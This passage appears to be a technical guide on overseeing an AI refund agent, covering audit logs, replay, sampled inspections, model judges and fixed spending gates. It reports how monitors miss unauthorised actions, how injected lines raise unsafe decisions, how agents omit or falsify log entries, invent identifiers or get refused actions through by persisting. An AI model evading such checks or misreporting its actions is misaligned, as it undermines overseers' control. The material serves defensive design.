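| Policy version | Refund policy 12, gate program 3.4 |
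| External data | Price 3,800 cents, copied from version 7 of the order |
| Model output | Reference to the stored text and the model's name |
| Decision | Allow |
| Hash of entry 4126 | 9c41… |
| Hash of this entry | e07b… |

The outcome record is a separate entry that refers back to number 4127 and adds the result, the time and the payment service's reference number. The gate doesn't use the model's output text, so replaying the gate's decision doesn't require that text, though other kinds of replay do.

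The record has to include the amount and the recipient. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that the minimum log fields in a draft internet standard for agents' identities include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met this minimum could contain "refund" without the $38.

A large state takes up a lot of space, so some systems store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The audit entries of the controller in Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) are largely hashes. A hash can confirm that a copy of the state is the right one, but a rerun needs the copy itself. Two copies of the same state have the same hash only if the software writes them in the same way. Chen's software therefore sorts the tables and rows, converts times to UTC and rounds decimal numbers to six places before computing the hash.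 The refund gate uses only a few numbers, so the shop can store the numbers themselves.

The links between entries matter as well. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test on the records of 44 runs in which agents developed trading strategies. A language model audited the records, with the same number of lookups in every condition. When the files were linked and ordered by stage of work, it found all the evidence, and the testers could reconstruct the authorisation decision in all 44 runs. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files had no links or ordering, and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no run could be replayed in either condition.

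### Hash-chained logs

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from outside the machine they run on, computes the hash of entry i as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and rᵢ is the content of the entry in a fixed format. If someone later changes the 3,800 cents in entry 4127 to 2,800, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they also replace the hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 4128. A program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report where it first breaks.

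Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every later hash. They can also cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes. To expose either change, a second party has to hold a recent hash and the number of entries. The shop could send both to its accountant every evening, so that an insider could rewrite only the current day's entries undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists timestamping services and public append-only logs as other places for the hash, and warns that if the same operator runs the append-only log, that operator still has to be trusted.

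A chain protects an entry only once it has been written. It can't show that the entry is true, or that the controller failed to write another entry. Zhao proves the point about missing entries by comparing two histories. In a version adapted to the shop, the agent pays two approved refunds in the first history and logs both. In the second, it also pays a third refund without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, including every hash and signature, so a checker that reads only the log must give the same result for both. If it confirms that every refund was approved, it is wrong about the second history.

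Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues that also showed this weakness in practice. They inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which builds a logging system of this kind, states that the system guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but not that it receives them all.

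The remedy is to compare the log with a second record that has a different writer. The payment service keeps its own list of refunds, which the shop can use for this. If a refund is on the list but not in the log, either it bypassed the gate or its log entry has disappeared. If a log entry is marked "paid" but the refund isn't on the list, the entry is false. In Zhao's worked example, an email gateway has delivered four messages and the agent's log contains three, but the comparison is inconclusive because a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. The shop can avoid this problem by giving the agent its own account with the payment service. The service's list doesn't help with checking refusals, because refused refunds don't appear on it.

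Approvals, too, should come from a system that the agent can't write to, and each should specify the order and the amount. If the agent's own chat window records that a manager clicked "yes" to a $38 refund, this shows only that the interface logged a click under the manager's account, according to Zhao.

Customers may have a right to have their data deleted, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may change. aiAuthZ computes its hashes from the decisions and from fingerprints of the content, and it encrypts the content and stores it separately. It can therefore erase the content later without breaking the chain, and it logs the erasure as a new entry. The shop should keep the gate's inputs apart from the customer's message so that it can delete the message and still rerun the decision.

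### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duty. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A refund agent probably belongs to neither group, though an agent that decided which customers may buy on credit might belong to the first. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, so a company can comply and still be unable to show that a manager approved every large refund.

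### Three kinds of replay

"We can replay every run" may mean any of three things, and they differ in what runs again.

| Kind of replay | What runs again | What comes from the record | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision replay | The gate | Request, state, policy version, external data | The decision follows from the recorded inputs |
| Workflow replay | The program around the model, including the gate | Every model output and tool result | The program takes the same steps when it gets those outputs |
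| Regeneration | The model | The model's full input, settings and random seed | The stored output is what this model produces from that input |

Replaying decisions requires no model calls, so the shop can rerun a whole month of them cheaply. If a result differs from the record, someone has altered the entry, the rerun used the wrong version of the gate, or the gate depends on an input that nobody recorded. Chen requires the results to match byte for byte and does not allow the gate to read the system clock or call a model to clarify a request. Tests cover the separate components, but Chen had not yet built the test that replays whole runs and compares every byte.

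Chen also uses decision replay to compare policies, by collecting an agent's proposals once and running them through many budgets. The shop could use this to find out which of last month's refunds a $40 limit would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done next, because a stored run contains only the proposals that followed the original decisions. In Chen's live test, the three models differed in how many more proposals they made after a refusal.

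Workflow replay reruns the surrounding program but feeds it stored outputs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) indexes each stored output by a hash of the complete request to the model, including the instructions, the model's name and the tool definitions. When the program makes a request with the same hash, it receives the stored output without running a model. If a programmer has changed the instructions, the hash no longer matches, which exposes the change. A controller that retries a request after a malformed reply should also store the attempt number, since both attempts would have the same hash.

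The replay must also read tool results from the record instead of calling the tools again, or it would issue the refund a second time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* mentions that durable-execution engines routinely use this method to resume a program after a crash.

A replay report should state which parts of the runs it compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the same decision through different tool calls and different information. If an agent refunds $38 in two runs but looks at the customer's photograph in only one, the runs match in their decisions but not in the information used.

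Regeneration is the only kind of replay that needs reproducible inference. Few tools for recording agents guarantee it. *NovaFabric* (2026) does not claim exact replay of hosted models, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often reruns produce the same action instead of assuming they will.

### Making the model repeat itself

A server's outputs vary mainly because batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. The direct remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, so that they add in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5%, which fell to about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, improved the method.

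This method slows the whole batch even when only some requests need reproducible answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with eleven requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The server had to use the slower kernels for all eleven, and its total output fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them in a reproducible way, and goes back to redo any that fail. The extra work grows with the share of requests that need reproducible answers. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the fast kernels but pads each batch to a controlled shape. It produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels, with the largest gains when many requests arrived together and all needed reproducible answers. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more latency for its system. These figures come from the developers, who used different chips, models and workloads, so they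 can't be used to rank the methods.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may also not be fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested such modes in two configurations each of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program. They varied the batch, how the server split a long input, whether it processed text as input or generated it step by step, and its reuse of stored work. They then compared the complete sets of token scores bit by bit.

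With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched every time in three of the four configurations. In the fourth, they matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between processing a text as input and generating it. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, but a provider can't promise identical outputs based on these results.

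Qin and colleagues used software to prove that none of these variations affects the scores of their own server program, Vosti, which also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible modes, but it is slower than the default modes of both programs and runs on only one graphics chip. The proof also assumes fixed weights, software and hardware, so the provider would have to keep all of these to regenerate an output from two years ago.

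A reproducible output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the example of a server that satisfies their definition by returning the same meaningless token for every request. Reproducing an output also doesn't explain why the model produced it. If the model proposed $60 for the kettle, regenerating the output only gives $60 again.

To look for the reason for a proposal, an investigator has to change something and see whether the proposal changes. Causal Agent Replay restores the exact state before a chosen step, alters it, and lets the agent continue. The shop could delete the customer's sentence about "all the trouble this caused" and see whether the model still adds compensation. Inference doesn't have to be reproducible if the investigator runs each version many times and compares how often the model proposes $60.

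A good record can also rule out some explanations. For each model call, Agent libOS lists what the runtime put into the model's input, what it left out and why (for example, because the text was too long). If the refund policy was missing from the input, the shop has found a likely cause without running the model.

### Whether stored outputs are enough

Supporters of reproducible models want to check the stored output itself. If the shop claims that the model proposed an unusual refund, an auditor who has only the shop's log can't rule out that an employee wrote the proposal. With reproducible inference, the auditor can give the recorded input to the same model and compare the answers. Engineers can also repeat a single failed request, whatever else the server was doing at the time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem rather than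 a fundamental limit.

Mandl and colleagues take the opposite view, that an organisation has to be able to trace how an accepted result came about and why the process accepted it. It can do this from the starting state, the path of the run, the verdict of the exit check and the resulting state, without needing the model to produce the same text twice. *NovaFabric* adds that hosted models change, so running a prompt again next month is a new experiment.

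Whether stored outputs are enough depends on whether the auditor trusts whoever stored them. They are enough when the shop investigates its own agent. An outside auditor who suspects forgery needs more, such as a rerun of the model or a copy of the output that the model's provider has signed or kept. The copy doesn't require anyone to preserve an old model. Stored outputs are the better choice for the refund agent because its limits on refunds and costs hold however a proposal came about, and the shop can't make a hosted model reproducible.

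### Choosing which cases to inspect

Someone still has to read the records for mistakes that the gate can't detect, such as a refund for a fault the customer invented. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 cases a month and the shop can inspect 5% of them. If it selects each case independently with probability q, and the month contains k violations, the chance that it inspects at least one violation is

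1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For q = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Share inspected | 1 violation | 5 violations | 20 violations | 60 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

So inspecting 5% of cases is a reasonable way to discover common problems but not rare ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 violations, the shop would have to inspect about 14% of cases. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of them, the 64% chance falls to 51%.

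The shop could instead use a fixed rule, such as "inspect every refund above $45". This is easy to reproduce and makes sense where mistakes are most expensive. But anyone who works out the rule can avoid inspection by claiming $44. If the shop selects refunds at random, they can learn only the probability of inspection.

Inspection games describe this contest between an inspector and someone who may cheat. Suppose a false claim gains a customer g if nobody inspects it and costs them f if somebody does. Cheating loses money on average if

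(1 − q)·g < q·f, which means q > g / (g + f).

With g = $38 and f = $152, the shop has to inspect more than 20% of such claims. For a $19 claim with the same penalty, just over 11% is enough. The shop should therefore inspect larger refunds more often, but still choose at random among them.

*Audit Games* (2013) extends the idea to an auditor who can inspect only one of n possible targets. The auditor first commits to a probability of inspecting each target and to a level of punishment. The adversary knows these and attacks the target that suits them best. To find the best strategy, the auditor assumes each target in turn is the one attacked, solves for the best probabilities and punishment in that case, and picks the best of the n solutions. Punishing can also harm the auditor, for example by creating a climate of fear, so the highest punishment isn't always the best. *Audit Games with Multiple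 Defender Resources* (2014) adds several inspectors who can each handle only some of the targets. The shop would need this version if only one employee could judge electrical faults.

Inspection rates can also depend on past events. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) calculates an example for companies that run models for others and lose a deposit if they cheat. When warning signals raised the audit rate moderately, the basic rate needed to deter cheating fell from 37% to 14.5%. With a stronger response, it fell to zero. The shop shouldn't go that far, because it would then never inspect cases of fraud that trigger no signal.

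All these calculations assume someone who weighs gains against penalties. Customers and employees may do that, but a fine won't stop a model from misreading a complaint. The shop can use inspections to find the model's mistakes, but can't count on them to deter any. The theory is also less useful when inspectors make mistakes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives several optimal policies but leaves open the case of unreliable or partial checks.

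### Making a random selection checkable

Random selection has a weakness of its own. If the reviewer announces that chance picked these 100 cases, nobody can tell whether they left out an embarrassing one. A seed fixed in advance solves this. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* explains, a hash deposited with a third party exposes later changes to a document without revealing the document. The shop can do the same with a random number:

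1. Before the month starts, the reviewer draws a long random number s, keeps it secret and gives SHA-256(s) to the accountant.
2. At the end of the month, the shop gives the accountant the last hash of its log, which fixes the list of cases.
3. The accountant draws a second random number v and announces it.
4. The reviewer reveals s. Case number i is selected if SHA-256(s, v, i), read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below 0.05.

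Anyone with the list of cases can now check that s matches the hash from the first step and repeat the selection. The result is as reproducible as a fixed rule, but nobody could have predicted it while the cases were still open. Including v prevents the reviewer from predicting the selection and warning a colleague, and including s prevents the accountant from trying many values of v and announcing a convenient one. The number s has to be long, because anyone could find a four-digit number by checking all 10,000 possibilities against the hash. The reviewer could still try to withdraw by claiming to have lost s, so the shop should treat a missing s as a failed audit and inspect every case.

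A language model shouldn't choose what to audit. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told them to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern, and each model answered 1,024 times. An attacker who knows how often each server is inspected and attacks the least inspected one succeeds 75% of the time against a perfectly even choice. The success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of its answers and server B in nearly all the rest.

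In related tests with other models and simpler choices, Gu and colleagues found that changing the temperature didn't remove the bias. Letting a model write and run code helped only if the code used a fresh seed, because otherwise the environment could return the same number every time. Larger models did well when the prompt supplied a random number and they only had to convert it into a choice. But the controller can do that conversion itself with one line of ordinary code, and anyone can check the result.

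## Rules that need a judgement

An audit finds an unjustified refund only after the shop has paid it. To stop such refunds beforehand, the gate would have to apply a rule like "refund only if the complaint is justified", which it can't compute from an order number and an amount. Much of the rule becomes computable if the shop splits it into smaller checks. The gate can check that the customer bought the kettle, that the carrier delivered it less than 30 days ago, that nobody has refunded it yet and that the complaint includes a photograph. It can't check whether the kettle broke in the post or the customer dropped it, because the shop's records don't show which happened.

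### Three ways to apply the remaining condition

The shop can replace the condition with a computable stand-in, such as "the customer has had no other refund in the past six months". The stand-in takes almost no compute and gives the same answer for the same facts. Under it, the shop refuses an honest customer whose second parcel also arrives broken, and pays a dishonest one the first time. Customers can also plan around it, as they can with a fixed inspection rule. But the shop can describe these errors in advance and decide whether to accept them.

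A model judge is a model or classifier that decides whether a proposal meets a rule. It could detect limescale in the crack from the photograph, which suggests that the kettle was used for some time after it broke. This check comes much closer to what the rule means. But the judge's errors vary with the wording of the complaint, the run and the model version, and a customer can write the complaint to influence the judge.

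A person can phone the customer, ask the warehouse and recognise a situation that nobody foresaw. But people are slow, and their attention drops when they have to approve many requests. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that an approval covers one action at the moment of the request, while the steps that led to it may already contain a violation. They treat approval as a step that a rule can require, which leaves the shop to decide when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer.

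In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent apply the rules itself, by reasoning through them before each important action. They liken it to an employee who has absorbed the company's rules and doesn't need watching. This approach avoids translating the policy into code, and it may well reduce the number of bad proposals. But they concede that the same question can get different compliance verdicts on different runs. Nothing stops the action when the reasoning goes wrong, so the agent's reasoning can't replace a gate.

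### Who decides which conditions are computable

Before choosing among these, someone has to sort the computable conditions from the ones that need a judgement. A shop with a dozen rules can do this by hand, but a bank's agent may face thousands of conditions written by regulators, and the bank may be tempted to let a model sort them.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which conditions are computable and which need judgement. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) labelled 832 conditions under several versions of the instructions, producing about 22,000 labels. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance for the US securities industry, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

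The models also erred in different directions on different texts. GPT-4o was the most cautious on the regulatory texts, where it labelled only 1% of the judgement conditions as computable. On the rules of a working credit agent, it mislabelled 71% of the judgement conditions as computable, while the other three models mislabelled 29% to 62%. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a system that treats a judgement as computable never sends it to anyone who could judge it.

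Agent rules probably mislead the models because they mention fields that look like data. One rule forbids the agent to set "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. One line of code could read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only show what the agent recorded. The shop would have the same problem if the agent filled in "fault confirmed" and the gate then read it.

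Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. On the credit agent's rules, all four models agreed that 41 conditions were computable and were wrong about seven of them, a precision of 83%. Calling every condition computable would have been right 67% of the time. Rhodes then tested the checks themselves. A check had to read fields that the agent can't write, give a different result when those fields changed, and give the same result when the record was reworded. This procedure accepted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, so precision barely improved and coverage halved. It also can't detect a check that covers only part of its rule. In one case, the check covered only one of the rule's three clauses.

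The credit agent's rules supplied only 73 conditions. Rhodes counted 24 of them as judgements, but 20 of those were mixed cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most of the models are also old, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later mislabelled 92% of the judgement conditions. The shop should therefore have a person sort the conditions once, before the agent runs.

### From written policy to code

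A computable rule also starts as a sentence that someone has to translate. Suppose the shop's policy reads "We refund damaged goods within 30 days unless the customer caused the damage." The 30 days could start at the order or the delivery and end with the complaint or the payment. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier work in which such ambiguity led to inconsistent enforcement when people translated policies by hand.

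Models make similar errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists missing deny rules and incomplete conditions among the security-critical errors in direct translation, and concludes that interpreting the policy is harder than writing the code. If the translation drops the "unless" clause, the program still compiles and handles ordinary refunds correctly, but it also pays for kettles that customers dropped. This kind of error can go unnoticed for a long time because few customers will report a refund they weren't owed, although they do complain when the gate wrongly refuses one.

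*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a translation from text to code. Coverage means that every requirement in the text appears in the code, and faithfulness means that every rule in the code follows from the text. To check coverage, the system numbers the requirements and links each rule to one of them. To check faithfulness, a model translates each rule back into English without access to the original text, and the system compares the two versions. If the back-translation reads "refund if the order is at most 30 days old", the shop can see that the code wrongly counts from the order date.

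Other systems improve parts of the process. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had one model write the rules and another criticise them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules, though wider coverage doesn't show that the added rules are right. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification, the code, and a machine-checked proof that the two match. The proof doesn't cover whether the specification matches the policy text, so a person still has to compare them. If the text is ambiguous, the rules may be incomplete or wrong, as *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) acknowledges of its own method.

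Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured the effect of errors in translating a user's request into conditions that code can check. In their synthetic tasks, one agent translated the request into a list of conditions, other agents worked out a decision, and ordinary code checked the decision against the list. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated the request, while a model judge caught 59.0% of the same decisions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the extracted list with a correct one, no unsafe decision got through, so the code's misses came from translation errors.

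An attacker can exploit the same weakness. One hostile line in the request, placed where the first agent would read it, raised the share of unsafe decisions from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. Stricter checks on the extracted list blocked all of these attacks but also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The checks used word lists taken from the fixed templates behind the attacks, so they would probably do worse against new attacks. The shop can avoid this particular risk by translating its policy once and having a person approve the result, instead of extracting rules from every message.

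### A deterministic rule with an uncertain input

For the conditions that remain a matter of judgement, the gate can still be deterministic. Kaptein and colleagues argue that it has to be, even when the policy's value is a probability. They write policy j as

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s* the action it proposes and Σ the state shared by all the organisation's agents. The value is the probability that s* would violate the policy. If the same inputs could give different values, the same run might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. An auditor couldn't reproduce decisions from the log, and nobody could state what the system guarantees.

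In this scheme, a model judge is a step in P, and the policy function reads its recorded output. In the shop, the judge might return 0.12 as the probability that the complaint about the kettle is unjustified. The controller stores this number with the judge's version. A fixed rule then allows the refund if the number is below 0.2 and sends the case to staff otherwise.

The decision is now repeatable but no more accurate. If the judge scores 17% of unjustified complaints below 0.2, those complaints pass, and they pass again on every replay. Keeping the judge on one version stops the provider's model updates from changing the error rate, but the rate can still change when customers start sending different complaints. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

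Storing the verdict removes one risk, which is that an agent could resubmit a complaint until it passes. Suppose an unjustified complaint has a 17% chance of passing each time it is judged. If the agent can submit it five times and each verdict is independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%. A controller that obtains one verdict and reuses it keeps the chance at 17%. The controller has to index the stored verdict by the order and the evidence, because otherwise a customer could get a new verdict by changing a few words.

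The judge also needs to be calibrated, so that about 12% of the complaints it scores at 0.12 turn out to be unjustified. Kaptein and colleagues say that current systems, including the commercial one they describe, often treat scores as measures of severity and haven't calibrated them. One of their example policies divides the sensitivity of the data an agent has read by the maximum, so reading data at level 3 of 5 gives 0.6, but that doesn't mean a violation is 60% likely. They say that without calibration their framework is "a useful approximation, not a rigorous guarantee".

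A similar problem arises when they combine policies into one score:

v = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Three policies with a score of 0.2 each give v = 0.49. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If all three policies respond to the same missing receipt, the true probability may be close to 0.2. Hard limits avoid this problem because a policy that returns 1 for a refund above $50 makes v equal to 1 whatever the other policies return.

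Their overall aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. This is a reasonable way to manage risks that can't be ruled out, but it gives only a statistical guarantee.

### How often people and judges miss

Anthropic has published error rates for both people and a model judge in Claude Code. In May 2026, the company reported that users approved about 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

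Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which experimenters replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the decline is a warning for any shop that plans to have one person approve hundreds of refunds.

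People may pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this may be because plans need more correction. Fixed limits reduce the number of questions, because nobody has to approve actions that the limits already make harmless. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a restricted environment, permission requests fell by 84%.

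The judge, which Anthropic calls auto mode, reviews only actions that fixed rules haven't allowed. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the errors with and without the second stage. "Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
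|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate in this table matches the May report's figure of about 83% of overeager actions caught by auto mode. It rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. A refund judge could similarly misread "my colleague will sort this out for you" in an old email as a promise to pay.

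Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the judge so that the agent can't talk the judge into a wrong decision. It also hides tool outputs, which may contain planted instructions. The shop can hide the agent's explanations too, but it can't hide the complaint, because the refund judge has to assess it. This makes the refund judge more exposed to manipulation than Anthropic's.

The miss rate depends heavily on the cases. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers. On attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, in which 81% of the unauthorised actions got through. Some never reached the judge because fixed rules had already allowed them, but the judge still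 missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review. This is a second-hand account, and the test concentrated on the hardest cases. A shop that adopts a judge with a published miss rate of 17% therefore can't assume the same rate for its own complaints.

### Misses over many attempts

Even a low miss rate adds up. If a judge misses each bad action with probability 17%, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad actions gets through is

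1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 84%.

Independence is an assumption, and it may be wrong in either direction. Suppose the ten actions are the same false claim with ten different order numbers, and the judge either catches all of them or misses all of them. The chance that at least one gets through is then only 17%. The average is 1.7 misses whether or not they are independent, so with $38 refunds the shop loses about $65 on average either way. But when the claims are the same, it usually loses nothing and sometimes loses $380. A fraudster who finds a claim that works will also repeat it, which raises the average.

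Anthropic's figures on prompt injection show that the simple formula for repeated attempts can be unreliable. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. If the 100 attempts were independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate is lower, even though an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who doesn't.

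One explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. If attempts never succeeded against 93% of the targets and succeeded 1.4% of the time against the other 7%, the overall success rate would be 0.1% for one attempt and 5.3% for 100. Rounding could also explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.8% over 100 independent attempts. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. To find out how often repeated attempts get past a judge, the shop has to test it with repeated attempts.

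A second judge, like a second signer, adds much only if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent judges that each miss 17% of cases would both miss only 2.9%, but Rhodes found that four models made the same mistakes about the credit agent's rules.

### What a judge does to task success

A judge also affects the agent's legitimate work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the study that Dantas and colleagues described, in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions but few tasks ended safely and correctly. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail tasks in 2,970 runs. In one version, the agent acted directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and judged each action, and the judge's instructions included the policy rules in only one of them.

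The agents did no better without a judge, so these results don't show that the judge prevented them from finishing their work. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of tasks without a judge and 21.5% with a judge that had the rules. It completed 0.0% and 0.6% of tasks, respectively, without any violation. Runs in which the judge refused something and nothing else went wrong succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs without refusals or errors. The small models were bad at the tasks anyway, so the study can't show how much a judge would lower a capable agent's completion rate. The versions with planning and judging used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, so the shop's $10 would cover at most half as many cases.

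The 94% also needs careful interpretation. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful retail runs still contained a violation, so the judge must have approved most of the actions that a separate audit counted as violations. Most of these violations involved invented identifiers. In one run, the customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. A fixed rule could prevent this by requiring every identifier to appear in the customer's messages or in an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose a similar rule but didn't test it. The shop should check whether a fixed rule could enforce a condition before it blames a judge for missing a violation.

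### A judge that can refuse but not grant

The shop can use an unreliable judge without giving up its worst-case limits if the judge can only refuse or escalate requests that the fixed rules would allow. Its verdict then becomes one more condition in the admission rule. Let F be the set of requests that the fixed rules allow at a given moment, and J the set that the judge approves. The gate allows

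F ∩ J ⊆ F.

This holds whatever J is. If a complaint makes the judge approve everything, the gate still allows only what is in F, and the shop pays at most $1,000 a day. If the judge could also grant exceptions, the gate would allow F ∪ J, and a manipulated judge could approve a refund of any size. A $60 refund that seems fair therefore has to go to a staff member, who pays it under their own authority and outside the agent's limits.

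The same principle applies if the judge times out or returns something unreadable, so the case goes to staff. Repeated refusals must never turn into permission. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, the system carried out the agent's last proposal after three refusals in a row so that the run could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but in a real shop an agent could get a refused action carried out by persisting. Anthropic instead stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

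The limit also has to be enforced outside the model that judges actions. Anthropic's auto mode now has "hard denies", a category of actions, such as data theft, that it should never approve, even if the user asks. But a hard deny still works only if the classifier classifies the action correctly. The shop's $50 limit doesn't depend on a classifier because the gate compares two numbers.

Under this design, the judge will refuse some legitimate refunds. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refund requests are unjustified and the shop's judge has the error rates from Anthropic's table. Real rates for refunds would differ, but the example shows the tradeoff between refusing legitimate refunds and approving unjustified ones.

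| Judge | Unjustified requests approved | Legitimate requests sent to staff | All requests sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 3 | 81 | 127 |
| Both stages | 9 | 4 | 45 |

At $38 per refund, the stricter judge saves the shop about $200 but sends 77 more legitimate requests to staff. It pays for itself only if each of these requests costs the shop less than about $2.60 in staff time and annoyed customers. It also raises the share of legitimate requests among the cases staff receive, from about one in twelve with both stages to nearly two in three with the first stage alone. Staff who find that most cases are legitimate may start approving them without checking them.

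## Testing the controller and measuring what it leaves to chance

The shop can predict how many legitimate requests its judge will send to staff only if it has measured the judge's error rates. A tester checks the $50 limit by looking for a larger refund that gets past the gate, because a single $60 refund would disprove the claim that no refund exceeds $50. The claim that at least 95% of refunds go to customers who were owed one allows for some wrong refunds, so to support it the shop has to examine a sample and work out how far the true rate could be from the sampled one.

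### Replacing the model with a generator

A worst-case guarantee covers every possible model output, but a real model produces only a narrow range of them. The refund agent may run for months without proposing a negative amount or sending 30 requests at once, so its normal operation is weak evidence of how the gate would handle either. The tester should therefore replace the model with a generator, a program that produces arbitrary and hostile proposals, and replace the payment service with a stand-in that records every payment it receives. A test fails if the recorded payments ever break a limit. The gate's own log is a poor substitute for this record, because a fault that miscounts refunds would miscount them in the log too.

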